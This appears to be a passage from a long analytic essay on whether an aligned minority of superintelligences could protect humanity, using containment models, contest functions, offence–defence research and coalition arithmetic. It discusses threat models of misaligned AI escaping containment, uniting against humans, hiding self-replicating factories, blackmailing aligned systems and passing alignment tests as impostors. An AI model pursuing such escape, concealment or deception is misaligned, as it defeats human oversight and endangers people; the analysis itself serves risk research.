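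The early figures look too optimistic for these priors. With a single system and nothing to contain it, the probability of catastrophe is the chance that the system turns errant. The 95th percentile of that prior is also about 15%, so by this measure ten systems are no better than one. The figure for two hundred is harder to explain. At the middle values, *c* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.37, the strongest of two hundred systems in the early scenario is typically about 15 times as capable as the median system. The best team the other 199 can form has about forty members, and its capacity after the asymmetry is only about 10 times the median. The strongest system could therefore usually escape, and the probability of catastrophe would be close to its chance of turning errant, which averages 5%. Under the priors, *c* and *a* are both at least this unfavourable a quarter of the time, so a confident bound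 of 1% can't be right unless the calculation differed from the description.

The finding that redundancy works worse as capabilities become more unequal is more believable, because it follows from the model's structure. In the later scenario, the strongest of two hundred systems would typically be two or three times as capable as the runner-up, and weaker systems would have to cooperate very well to make up the difference.

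Even if the figures were right, they would have little bearing on an aligned minority. If each system has a 5% chance of turning errant, about 95% of them are on humanity's side, whereas in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment only 10% are.

### From containment to a survival threshold

The model can still produce a threshold for such a world, though this step is not in Jensen's essay. Suppose all systems are equally capable, *A* of them are aligned and *B* are misaligned, and the misaligned ones fight together as a single side. Both sides pay the same collaboration cost. The aligned side wins if

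*a* × *A*^(1 − *c*) > *B*^(1 − *c*).

Solving for the aligned share, *A*/(*A* + *B*), gives the survival threshold:

θ = 1 / (1 + *a*^(1/(1 − *c*))).

| Asymmetry *a* | θ at *c* = 0 | θ at *c* = 0.5 | θ at *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (escape is easier) | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 1 (neither is easier) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 (capture is easier) | 33% | 20% | 3% |

When neither side has an advantage, the aligned side needs a majority whatever the collaboration cost. When one side has an advantage, a higher collaboration cost increases the number of extra systems the other side needs. At *a* = 0.37, the aligned side needs 2.7 times the capacity of its opponents. With perfect cooperation, that takes 2.7 times as many systems, but at *c* = 0.5 each extra system adds less capacity, so it takes about seven times as many. The same effect helps humanity if capture is easier than escape, because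 then the misaligned side needs the extra systems. An aligned tenth of the population would be enough at *a* = 2 and *c* = 0.8, but not at any other combination in the table.

Suppose instead that the misaligned systems act separately, and the aligned systems face them one at a time without the others intervening. The aligned side then needs enough systems to contain a single opponent of equal capability, so *A* must be greater than (1/*a*)^(1/(1 − *c*)). If *a* is 0.37, it needs three systems when *c* is 0 and eight when *c* is 0.5. This number doesn't depend on the size of the population. At *c* = 0.5, eight aligned systems would be enough in a population of a hundred or ten thousand, whereas 88% of the population would have to be aligned to contain a united opposition.

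Nine thousand misaligned systems might be no more dangerous than nine if they never unite to attack and never happen to attack at the same time. The second condition is hard to meet even if the systems have nothing to do with each other. Take the forum post's largest scenario, with 1,000 aligned systems and 9,000 misaligned ones, and suppose that containing each attacker requires a team of eight. If 1% of the misaligned systems are attacking at any given time, the aligned side needs 720 systems. If 2% are, it needs 1,440, which is more than it has. So the critical mass is a fixed number only if attacks are rare enough to come one at a time. If each misaligned system attacks at some steady rate, the number of defenders required grows with the population, and the threshold is again a share of all systems.

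The fixed number also grows quickly as cooperation gets harder. At *a* = 0.37, it rises from 8 to 145 when *c* goes from 0.5 to 0.8, and at *c* = 1 no number of equally capable systems is enough. Jensen's prior gives a one in five chance that *c* is above 0.8.

### Power in a few hands

These thresholds assume equal capabilities, so a share of systems is the same as a share of power. If capabilities can differ but cooperation is perfect, only total capability matters, and the aligned side needs 1/(1 + *a*) of it, however many systems it consists of.

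If cooperation is imperfect, how each side's power is divided also matters. Suppose one aligned system has a capability of 30 and seventy misaligned systems have a capability of 1 each, with *a* = 1. The aligned side has 30% of the power but only 1.4% of the systems. With perfect cooperation, the misaligned side wins by 70 to 30. But at *c* = 0.5, the seventy misaligned systems have a combined capacity of only about 8.4, and the aligned system beats them easily. In the same way, one misaligned system with 30% of the power would defeat seventy aligned ones.

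In this model, a given amount of power counts for more when fewer systems hold it. This is a problem for the critical-mass argument, which is appealing because luck averages out in a large population. If power is concentrated in a few systems, the outcome depends on whether those few are aligned, and luck doesn't average out over so few, however many other systems exist. In the example with one strong system and seventy weak ones, at *c* = 0.5, humanity's chance of survival is roughly the chance that the strong one is aligned, much as it would be in a unipolar world.

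### A chance of winning instead of a cut-off

Under Jensen's containment rule, a team with a capacity of 10.8 always beats a system with a capability of 10, and a team with 9.9 always loses. Real conflicts are less predictable, and economists usually describe them with a contest success function, which converts the two sides' resources into each side's chance of winning. These functions are also called "technologies of conflict" in the literature that Garfinkel and Skaperdas survey in *Economics of Conflict*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that their model of attack and defence times also contains a contest success function, but a deterministic one, in which the timings settle whether an attack succeeds.

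The best-known version is the Tullock function, which *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) gives as

chance of winning = *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ),

where *x* and *y* are the two sides' resources. The exponent *r* determines how strongly the contest favours the better-resourced side. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding". The following figures illustrate what this means for an aligned side facing a united opposition.

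| Exponent *r* | Chance with 10% of the power | Chance with 30% of the power | Share of power needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 99% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 16% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 3% | 63% |

There is no sharp threshold, so the critical mass needed depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. With a higher exponent, a strong side needs less of an advantage to be nearly certain of winning, and a weak side has less chance. The function turns into a cut-off at half of the power only as the exponent becomes very large.

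In the ten per cent thought experiment, the row for an exponent of 1 implies that humanity has a 10% chance of survival if a tenth of the power is aligned and everything depends on one contest. That is the same chance it would have with a single random superintelligence. Having many superintelligences improves the odds only if the exponent is below 1 or the contest isn't a straight fight between two sides. With an exponent of 2, for example, an aligned side that pools a tenth of the power has about a 1% chance against a united opposition, but about a 53% chance in a free-for-all against ninety separate systems with 1% of the power each.

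The answer also depends on what the function's output means. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes that it can be either the probability of victory or the proportion of the prize that each side wins. If an aligned side with 30% of the power has a 30% chance of taking everything, humanity will probably not survive. If that side is sure to keep 30% of the world's resources, humanity probably will, since people could live on far less. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) makes the same distinction. It describes a "lottery" version of the function, in which one side wins outright, as a natural fit for electronic warfare, where investing more in a countermeasure makes it work more often but it may still fail on any occasion. Conflict between superintelligences might consist of many such engagements, which would favour the stronger side because luck averages out.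 If a side with a 30% chance in each engagement had to win most of eleven to survive, its chance of survival would be about 8%.

Whether a side's *share* of power is the right measure also depends on the choice of function. The Tullock function gives the same result if both sides double their resources. Hirshleifer contrasts ratio models like this with models in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources and follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Suppose such a curve gives a side with 3 units of power a 40% chance against a side with 7. If both sides grow tenfold, to 30 and 70, the same curve gives the weaker side a chance of about 2%, though its share is still 30%. Under a difference model, an aligned minority could therefore lose its protection just because every system became more powerful.

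*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes Stergios Skaperdas's work on the conditions that lead to a ratio model. One condition is anonymity, which means that a side's chance of winning depends on its resources, not on which side it is. An advantage for attackers or defenders breaks this condition. The simplest way to include such an advantage is to multiply the aligned side's term by Jensen's *a*. With 30% of the power and an exponent of 1, the aligned side's chance would then be 46% at *a* = 2 and 14% at *a* = 0.37. But contest functions of this kind don't cover a surprise attack that destroys the other side before it can use its resources.

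### What an alignment tax does to the count

The alignment tax is the reason most often given for expecting aligned systems to have less power than their numbers suggest. If each aligned system is less capable than a misaligned one by a fraction *t*, and a share *s* of systems is aligned, then the aligned share of power is

*s*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *st*).

If 30% of systems are aligned and the alignment tax is 20%, the aligned systems hold about 26% of the power. At a tax of 50% they hold about 18%, and 46% of systems would have to be aligned for them to hold 30% of the power.

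A modest tax can do more damage than these figures suggest, because both the contest exponent and the collaboration cost magnify its effect. With 30% of systems aligned, a 20% tax lowers the aligned side's chance of winning from 30% to 26% at an exponent of 1, but from about 3.3% to 1.4% at an exponent of 4. In the containment model, the tax has the same effect as multiplying *a* by 1 − *t*. With no other asymmetry, a 20% tax raises the share of systems that must be aligned from 50% to 56% with perfect cooperation, to 61% at *c* = 0.5 and to 75% at *c* = 0.8. Where eight aligned systems could contain one opponent without the tax, twelve are needed with it.

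The power-weighted share can also fall below the headcount even if aligning a system doesn't make it less powerful, because more capable systems may be harder to align. Jensen thinks the chance of turning errant is more likely to rise with capability than to fall, because more advanced AIs would probably have more complicated motivations, but calls this "something of a wild guess" and keeps the chance constant. A reader of the LessWrong version suggested that a more capable AI could also find more ways to manipulate its human supervisors, but noted that this applies only while human supervision still matters. Jensen's model is about what happens afterwards.

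The size of the tax may depend on competition between developers. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a post on Jensen's blog, each developer divides its effort between safety and performance, and its chance of winning the market is its share of total performance. As an illustration, suppose two developers have equal budgets and performance is proportional to spending. If one spends a fifth of its budget on safety and the other spends nothing, the careful one has a 44% chance of winning. A disaster caused by either developer hurts both, so each benefits from the other's safety spending without paying for it. In the post's numerical example, a risky action triples a developer's payoff but has a one in two chance of leaving everyone with nothing. If both developers play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and the other 0.5. Both therefore take the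 risk, and each can expect only 0.75.

Giving careful developers more computing power is one way to raise the aligned share of power without aligning more systems, but *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* finds that this can backfire. A subsidy for a safety-conscious developer may lead its competitors to take more risks to catch up, whereas the careful developer would respond less recklessly if a competitor received the money. Subsidising the careful developer is usually better if its competitor sees almost no danger, since that competitor already spends little on safety. When the two differ only moderately in how seriously they take the risk, the effect can go either way, and the subsidy may help the careful developer align its systems while leading to misaligned ones elsewhere.

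## Could one hostile superintelligence be enough to end humanity?

The containment and contest models both assume that the aligned systems get to use their resources. If a misaligned system could kill everyone before the others reacted, humanity would survive only if every system were aligned. With *N* independent systems, each aligned with probability *p*, the chance of that is *p*ᴺ. If *p* were 10%, adding a second superintelligence would cut the chance of survival from one in ten to one in a hundred.

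At the other extreme, defence is so easy that one aligned system can protect people from all the rest. The chance of survival is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and every extra system raises it. These illustrative figures compare the two cases.

| Systems | All must be aligned, *p* = 10% | All must be aligned, *p* = 90% | All must be aligned, *p* = 99% | One guardian is enough, *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
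| 1 | 10% | 90% | 99% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 35% | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 0.003% | 37% | 99.997% |

If every system has to be aligned, correlation between systems helps. If five developers build a hundred systems, and each developer has a 90% chance of aligning its whole line, there is a 59% chance that all hundred are aligned.

Most of the disagreement concerns the cases in between. Suppose each misaligned system has a chance *q* of destroying humanity before the others stop it. If the systems are independent, humanity survives with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)ᴺ. For a hundred systems and a base rate *p* of 10%, that is about 91% if *q* is 0.1%, 40% if it is 1%, and 1% if it is 5%. A hundred systems are safer than a single system, which would have a 10% chance of being aligned, only if *q* is below about 2.5%. With ten thousand systems, that threshold falls to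 about one in 3,900.

The value of *q* depends on how many misaligned systems could destroy humanity and on how many would try, because a system can have no wish to keep people alive without wanting to kill them.

### The offence–defence balance

Whether a system could destroy humanity depends partly on the offence–defence balance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes this as the relative ease of attacking and defending. One of its measures divides the defender's spending by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is one third. A higher ratio means that attacking is easier. The balance depends on the kind of attack and its aim, so data centres might be easy to defend even if cities are not.

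In the containment model, the asymmetry *a* has a similar role, but it is a constant. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance can change as both sides invest more, even if neither gets ahead of the other. Their clearest example is the search for software flaws. An attacker wants "zero-days", flaws that the defender hasn't found. If a program has *V* flaws, and the two sides put in efforts *A* and *D*, the attacker can expect to hold

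min(*V*, *A*) × (*V* − min(*V*, *D*)) / *V* zero-days.

If there are ten flaws and each side puts in one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the two sides will probably find different flaws. The figure rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "OD-scaling", in which growing investment favours offence at first and defence later. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can fill them. In 1940, Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

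This is encouraging for a world of superintelligences, which could put enormous effort into defence. But in the example, when the defender has found nine out of ten flaws, the attacker still expects 0.9 zero-days, so the defender is no better off than at the start. If a single flaw could be fatal, people aren't safe until the defenders have found very nearly all of them. The model also leaves out the new flaws that appear whenever someone writes new software.

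The model also treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, a simplification that works against the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Similar AI systems make similar mistakes, and they may find similar flaws too. Resemblance between aligned and misaligned systems would then help the defender, though it makes it harder for one to oversee the other.

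OD-scaling also requires that defenders can eventually cover every avenue of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence, because interceptors miss and can get in each other's way. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target and the defender fires two at every missile. A quarter of the missiles get through on average, so an attack with four missiles lands one hit and an attack with four hundred lands a hundred. More investment on both sides only makes the attack more destructive. With drone swarms, Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is plausible but far from certain that defenders could fill the airspace around a target.

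They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. These attacks may be the most important case for human survival, since a pathogen could spread without destroying anything a misaligned system needs, and protecting billions of people takes longer than updating software.

### Evidence from AI in cyber security

Cyber security offers the most evidence about the balance between attack and defence, because AI systems already do both. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model tried to take over a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos completed it in three of ten runs.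 A later version completed it in six, according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*. No model in the test showed diminishing returns as its computing budget grew. But the simulated network had no active defences, so the test didn't show whether AI can beat a defender with the same tools.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) summarises why many researchers expect AI to favour attackers. An attacker can fail many times and needs only one working exploit, whereas a defender has to stop every attack, and repairs are slow and mustn't interrupt the service. The paper then describes live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws in the 23 contests, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When defenders also had to keep their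 services running or prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

*Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as an equilibrium, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. A real advantage for one side could easily fail to show up in twenty-three contests. Patching a flaw is also a different task from breaking in, so comparing the two percentages doesn't measure the balance between attackers and defenders. The contests are still evidence against the idea that AI must give attackers a runaway lead.

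The record on finding and repairing flaws is mixed. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. As an illustration based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an equally good attacker searching independently would also find 77% of the flaws, and 39% of those would still be unpatched, so it could use about 30% of the total. R&D World reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was unimpressed by Mythos because it found only one minor flaw in 178,000 lines. Earlier AI tools had already found more, so curl's defenders may be approaching saturation, with few flaws left to find, or Mythos may have missed some.

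The best evidence that frontier AI helps cyber defence comes from a study of Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Mythos. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so the extra flaws were apparently ones that no attacker was using.

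Glasswing also gave defenders a tool that attackers lacked. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra effort by the defender alone never helps the attacker, but the outcome is harder to determine when both sides improve. But Mosk also found that outside researchers, who sell the flaws they find, reported about half as many in the protected firms' code and more in other firms' code. Hostile attackers might likewise move to weaker targets.

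Some attacks still look much cheaper than defending against them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in apparent bug fixes. The attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defence, and automated defences caught only around 62% of attempts. But the paper allows that defensive AI could restore the balance in the long run, which would fit the OD-scaling pattern. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites recent predictions that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, and argues that defenders need offensive agents to keep up.

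The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that the balance depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research is funded and which standards apply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a similar view from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that defenders will succeed if they adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. An aligned share of 10% might therefore protect people if the aligned systems had the best hardware and first access to every new technique, but might fail if they had neither.

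### Attack time, defence time and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure the balance between AGIs in time instead of spending. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model begins with two AGIs, a leader and a follower. Each goes through a "takeoff", which ends when it is free to pursue its goals and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The model has four durations:

- takeoff time (TT), which is the same for both;
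- lag time (LT), the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's;
- attack time (AT), how long the leader then needs to prepare and launch an attack;
- defence time (DT), how long the follower needs to put up a defence.

A successful attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack is ready at TT + AT and the defence at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader wins if

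AT < LT + DT.

The follower starts late, so it must defend faster than the leader can attack. The leader wins if the follower's lag and defence time together exceed the attack time, and either one alone can be long enough.

Since nobody knows the real durations, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat each one as normally distributed and calculate, for two cases, the probability that the leader wins.

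| | Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, quick attack | mean 60, SD 3 | mean 6, SD 1 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 1 |
| Short lead, slow attack | mean 15, SD 3 | mean 30, SD 3 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 0.003 |

With the long lead, the attack is ready an average of 57 time units before the defence. With the short lead, the defence is ready after an average of 18 units and the attack after 30. The leader could then win only if the durations differed from their averages by a combined 12 units, about 2.75 standard deviations.

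Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose these numbers to show how the model works, not as forecasts. In another example, someone who is confident that the lag will last months while attack and defence take days gets at least a 92% chance of a single winner. They argue provisionally that it is fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack and that the lag is longer than the attack time. They draw partly on older cyber security research, which found that offence has the advantage at low levels of investment. On their assumptions, then, the multipolar world they consider safer is far from certain.

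In a more elaborate version of the model, the AGIs choose whether to attack, and they almost always do unless a failed attack would leave them much worse off. More rivals make attacking less attractive because an AGI that wants sole control has to divide its resources among the attacks and defeat every rival before any has a defence ready. If it had an independent 90% chance of beating each rival, for example, it would have an 81% chance of beating two but only a 35% chance of beating ten. More rivals also mean more potential attackers, which makes a defence more important.

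Uncertainty about who is ahead has a similar effect. An AGI that might be behind has to consider that a rival could strike while the AGI is still preparing its own attack. This makes its attack less likely to succeed and a defence more likely to be needed, so it has more reason to defend first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour making AGIs less certain of their position and of their opponents' capabilities.

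All of this concerns whether several AI systems persist, not whether humans do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think the model suits a conflict between AGIs and humanity, because lag and takeoff times have no natural meaning for people. They also expect that disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war than a cyber attack. A multipolar outcome in the model could therefore consist of well-defended superintelligences and no people. An aligned system also has more to defend than a misaligned one of equal power, since it must protect both itself and billions of humans who can't back themselves up. More rivals may make the world safer if attackers target only other AI systems, but not necessarily if people are the easiest target.

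### How many would want to destroy everything?

The calculation with *p*ᴺ treats every misaligned system as a killer. A model of rare bad actors in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* separates the few who would destroy everything from the many who merely want something different. Forethought, a research organisation, asks how many people with differing values should share power after AI has transformed the world. The model has four kinds of powerholder:

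- "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings and devote most of their resources to it;
- "rivals", who want the same distant resources for incompatible purposes;
- "easygoers", who are content with a good life closer to home;
- "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value of the future to zero.

If there is no destroyer, the value of the future is the share of resources that bodhisattvas get when they split them with rivals. Adding powerholders helps at first, because each one might be a bodhisattva. Once there is probably at least one bodhisattva, adding more powerholders mainly increases the risk of a destroyer.

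As "a wild guess", the piece puts the destroyer rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. More powerholders then increase the expected value of the future up to about 10,000 and reduce it after that. Under the same guess, the chance of having no destroyer at all is about 91% with ten thousand powerholders, 44% with a million and 2% with a hundred million. (These three percentages are calculations from the stated range and do not appear in the piece.)

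The powerholders in this model are humans who differ from one another about as much as two people picked at random, and the outcome it measures is the value of the future, not survival. A world that kept everyone alive but wasted the rest of the universe would score badly. The figure of 10,000 is therefore not an estimate of how many superintelligences could safely coexist. Forethought's piece also considers it "rather unlikely" that a single actor could destroy a great deal of value, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a speculative process that would destroy the universe. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes the possible methods of galactic-scale destruction as scientifically uncertain.

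The distinction between being misaligned and trying to destroy humanity also applies to AI, though the proportions may differ. If 90 out of 100 systems are misaligned but only one misaligned system in a thousand would try to kill everyone, humanity has about a 91% chance of surviving, even if every attempt would succeed. But a misaligned superintelligence could also kill people without wanting to, for instance by taking over farmland or heating the planet with its machinery. Few people try to destroy humanity, partly because most care about others and all need a habitable planet, but an AI may not care about others or need a habitable planet.

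### Would fear of punishment be enough?

People who expect a balance among AI systems often compare a rogue superintelligence to a criminal. Every society has some violent people, but they rarely destroy it, because others can stop them. On this view, enough aligned AI systems can contain and eventually shut down a rogue, unless offence has a strong advantage. This is plausible, but it leaves open how many aligned systems are enough, which is the survival threshold. Violent criminals are also a small minority who usually have far fewer resources than the state, whereas in the ten per cent thought experiment the misaligned systems outnumber the aligned ones by nine to one.

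Containment would be easier if most misaligned systems never attacked. Security specialists often speak of a "defender's dilemma", in which the attacker can fail repeatedly but the defender cannot fail once. The IRA made the same point after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984: "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always." In the reverse situation, the "attacker's dilemma", an intruder has to stay hidden through every stage of an attack, while the defender has to notice only one. A 32-step attack with a 5% risk of discovery at each step would go unnoticed about 19% of the time. If the risk were 10%, that would fall to about 3%.

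The risk of discovery deters an attacker only if it expects to be punished and values what it would keep under peace. Ten equally powerful systems might each hold a tenth of the world's resources and value twice the resources twice as much. If a successful attacker takes everything and one that gets caught loses everything, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10%. With a hundred such systems, each holding a hundredth, the threshold falls to 1%. More rivals make victory harder, as in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, but they also leave each system with less to lose.

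A misaligned system would gain much less by attacking only people, so even a modest risk of punishment might deter it. For this to work, aligned systems would have to retaliate for an attack on people as they would for an attack on themselves, and misaligned systems would have to believe that they would.

They would also have to identify the attacker. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models a defender that faces several possible attackers and gets only a noisy signal about which of them attacked. If one becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts toward it and away from the others, which makes them more aggressive too. With ninety misaligned systems, a single reckless one could draw blame for attacks by the rest. An engineered disease might be particularly hard to trace.

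Making attacks somewhat harder may not help either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence has a large advantage, since a few arms are then enough to keep the peace. They are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy arming and any wars are large. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but also short and less damaging. This comparison covers only the states that fight, however, and even a short war between superintelligences could be fatal to the people caught between them.

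Seth Herd doubts that deterrence would work against superintelligences. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he considers systems that obey their human controllers and can improve themselves. One controller could order a system to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and use them to become more intelligent and invent new weapons. It could do this underground or far from Earth if rivals were watching everywhere else. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. An attacker willing to sacrifice most of the world would have many options, such as faking messages to provoke a nuclear war or diverting asteroids towards Earth.

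If Herd is right, neither condition for deterrence holds, because rivals can't see the attacker's preparations and the attacker can survive their retaliation. The offence–defence balance in any single domain would also matter less, since the attacker can choose the domain. Herd cites Eli Tyre, who argues that conflict between AI systems will tend towards methods that favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that are cheap or easy to conceal. Strong cyber defences would then mainly lead attackers to use other methods.

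Herd thinks people could survive a few government-controlled superintelligences, but that even these would not stay safe "indefinitely". He compares them to nuclear weapons, which have not ended civilisation so far, but only nine countries have them. Keeping the number small matters so much in his scenario because it resembles the case in which every system must be safe. If each controller had a 95% chance of never ordering such an attack, the chance that all of them would refrain would be 77% with five controllers and 0.6% with a hundred.

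Herd's conclusion depends heavily on whether a system could expand in secret. Factories need energy and materials and give off heat, and other superintelligences would be looking for them. Herd considers universal surveillance by a group of loosely cooperating AGIs as a way to prevent new ones from appearing, although he isn't sure that it could preserve privacy. Forethought similarly suggests that others could refuse to let a potential destroyer leave the solar system until it had made commitments they could verify. Either measure would have to be in place before any system had somewhere to hide.

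## Would misaligned systems unite, and would aligned ones?

Containing a rogue system, punishing an attack and watching for hidden factories all require several superintelligences to act together, so the number of aligned systems humanity needs depends on which systems would side with each other. In the containment model, eight aligned systems could be enough if opponents attacked one at a time, but if opponents acted together, the aligned side needed at least half of all systems unless capture was easier than escape.

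### A shared goal against scattered ones

The case for a low threshold rests on 142857's point that aligned systems, unlike misaligned ones, would all work in the same direction. Aligned systems may disagree about much, including which people should be in charge, but an attack on humanity would be a loss for all of them. One misaligned system might want to cover the Earth in solar panels and another in radio telescopes, so each would be at least as much of an obstacle to the other as people are.

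Thane Ruthenis disputes this conclusion in his forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, discussed below. One reader who replied to the post expected two camps to form. Systems that were at least partly aligned would unite around humanity's interests, the obvious thing for them to agree on, and the misaligned ones would form an alliance of convenience in response. The reader compared this to the Second World War, in which the Allies shared a commitment to democracy, while Germany and Japan had little in common and would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won.

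This comparison is weaker support for a low threshold than it seems. Even if it holds, the misaligned systems would stay united for as long as the war lasted, and an aligned minority does worst when they are united. The Allies also had more people and industry than the Axis, and one of their largest armies was that of the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy. Shared values may have held part of the alliance together, but it won with most of the world's power on its side, while the aligned camp in the ten per cent thought experiment would have only a tenth.

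A shared goal also helps only if the aligned systems can recognise each other. Suppose ten systems out of a hundred are aligned, and a test for alignment passes 90% of the aligned systems and 10% of the misaligned ones. Nine of each would pass, so half of the alliance would be impostors. With an error rate of 1%, about eleven systems would pass, and only one would be an impostor. Misaligned systems would have a strong reason to try to pass, since the alliance's plans for defending people would be useful to an attacker.

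The aligned systems' shared goal is also a weakness, because a threat to people works only against systems that care about them. One reader of 142857's post about "sufficiently many Godzillas" thought that a war between aligned and misaligned AIs could be worse for people than a single misaligned AI. A misaligned AI without rivals might keep people alive for its own purposes, but one at war could torture people to blackmail the aligned side. Aligned systems could make such blackmail pointless by refusing to give in, if their opponents believed they would refuse.

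### Small states and swing votes

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make their comparison with small states in a single sentence, but a weighted vote shows how a weak member of a coalition can have influence. Suppose two misaligned blocs hold 45% and 35% of the power, an aligned bloc holds 20%, and winning takes more than half. No bloc can win alone, but any two can win together, so the aligned bloc has as much influence as the largest one. If one misaligned bloc holds 55%, it doesn't need a partner, and the aligned bloc's 20% gives it no influence.

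Between these extremes, the aligned side's influence depends on how its opponents are divided. One measure of a bloc's influence is the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the probability that the bloc takes a coalition's total power past half when blocs join in random order. The following figures are for an aligned bloc with 10% of the power.

| How the misaligned 90% is divided | How often the aligned bloc is decisive |
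|---|---|
| 45% and 45% | 33% |
| 50% and 40% | 17% |
| 51% and 39% | never |
| 30%, 30% and 30% | never |
| nine blocs of 10% | 10% |

Dividing the opposition doesn't always help. If three opposing blocs each hold 30% and the aligned side holds 10%, the aligned side has no influence, because any two blocs have a majority without it, while one bloc plus the aligned side has only 40%.

But a conflict between superintelligences need not work like a vote, where 51% always beats 49%. If attacking is easier than containing an attack, a coalition may need far more than half of the power. At Jensen's median asymmetry of 0.37, it needs about 73% even with perfect cooperation. In the example with blocs of 45%, 35% and 20%, the aligned bloc could then no longer decide the outcome by joining another bloc, because even with the largest it would have only 65%.

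Voting rules also make a small partner look more attractive than it may be in a war. If the winners divide everything in proportion to their power, the 35% bloc would get 64% of the total by winning with the 20% aligned bloc, but only 44% by winning with the 45% misaligned bloc. In a war, however, the smaller coalition is more likely to lose. Under the Tullock contest function with an exponent of 2, the 35% and 20% blocs together would beat the 45% bloc about 60% of the time, whereas the two misaligned blocs would beat the aligned one 94% of the time. The 35% bloc could therefore expect 38% of the total if it joined the aligned bloc and 41% if it joined its misaligned rival, which makes the rival the slightly better partner in a war.

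The history of small states suggests that they also need something to offer. Drezner's *The Middle Power Dilemma?* presents the view that weaker states could bargain for aid, arms and market access during the Cold War because the superpowers valued their allegiance, military bases and position as buffers. Egypt, India, Pakistan and Yugoslavia all did this. On the same view, middle powers find such bargaining harder today because the United States and China have more ways to force others to comply.

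An aligned superintelligence would have its own power to offer, whereas humanity on its own might have nothing to offer once superintelligences no longer needed human labour or permission. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the comparison to explain how humanity could have influence when most superintelligences are misaligned, but it fits an aligned minority better than it fits humanity.

### Whom would a balance of power protect?

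Weak states can also benefit from a rivalry between stronger ones, because each strong state wants to stop the others from winning. *Collections* (2023), an essay on how states balance against each other, explains that weaker powers have more independence while the rivalry lasts, so they tend to side against whichever power gets ahead, as players of strategy games do.

Some people expect superintelligences to ally against a leader, as players do in strategy games. In such a game, a player with a small lead can use it to gain more land, which supports a bigger army, which wins more land. The other players foresee this and unite against the leader, and after some diplomacy the game often settles into two alliances of almost equal strength. A superintelligence with a modest lead might likewise be able to defeat any one rival but not several at once. Its rivals can unite in time only if the leader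 grows slowly enough, which is more likely if growth brings diminishing returns.

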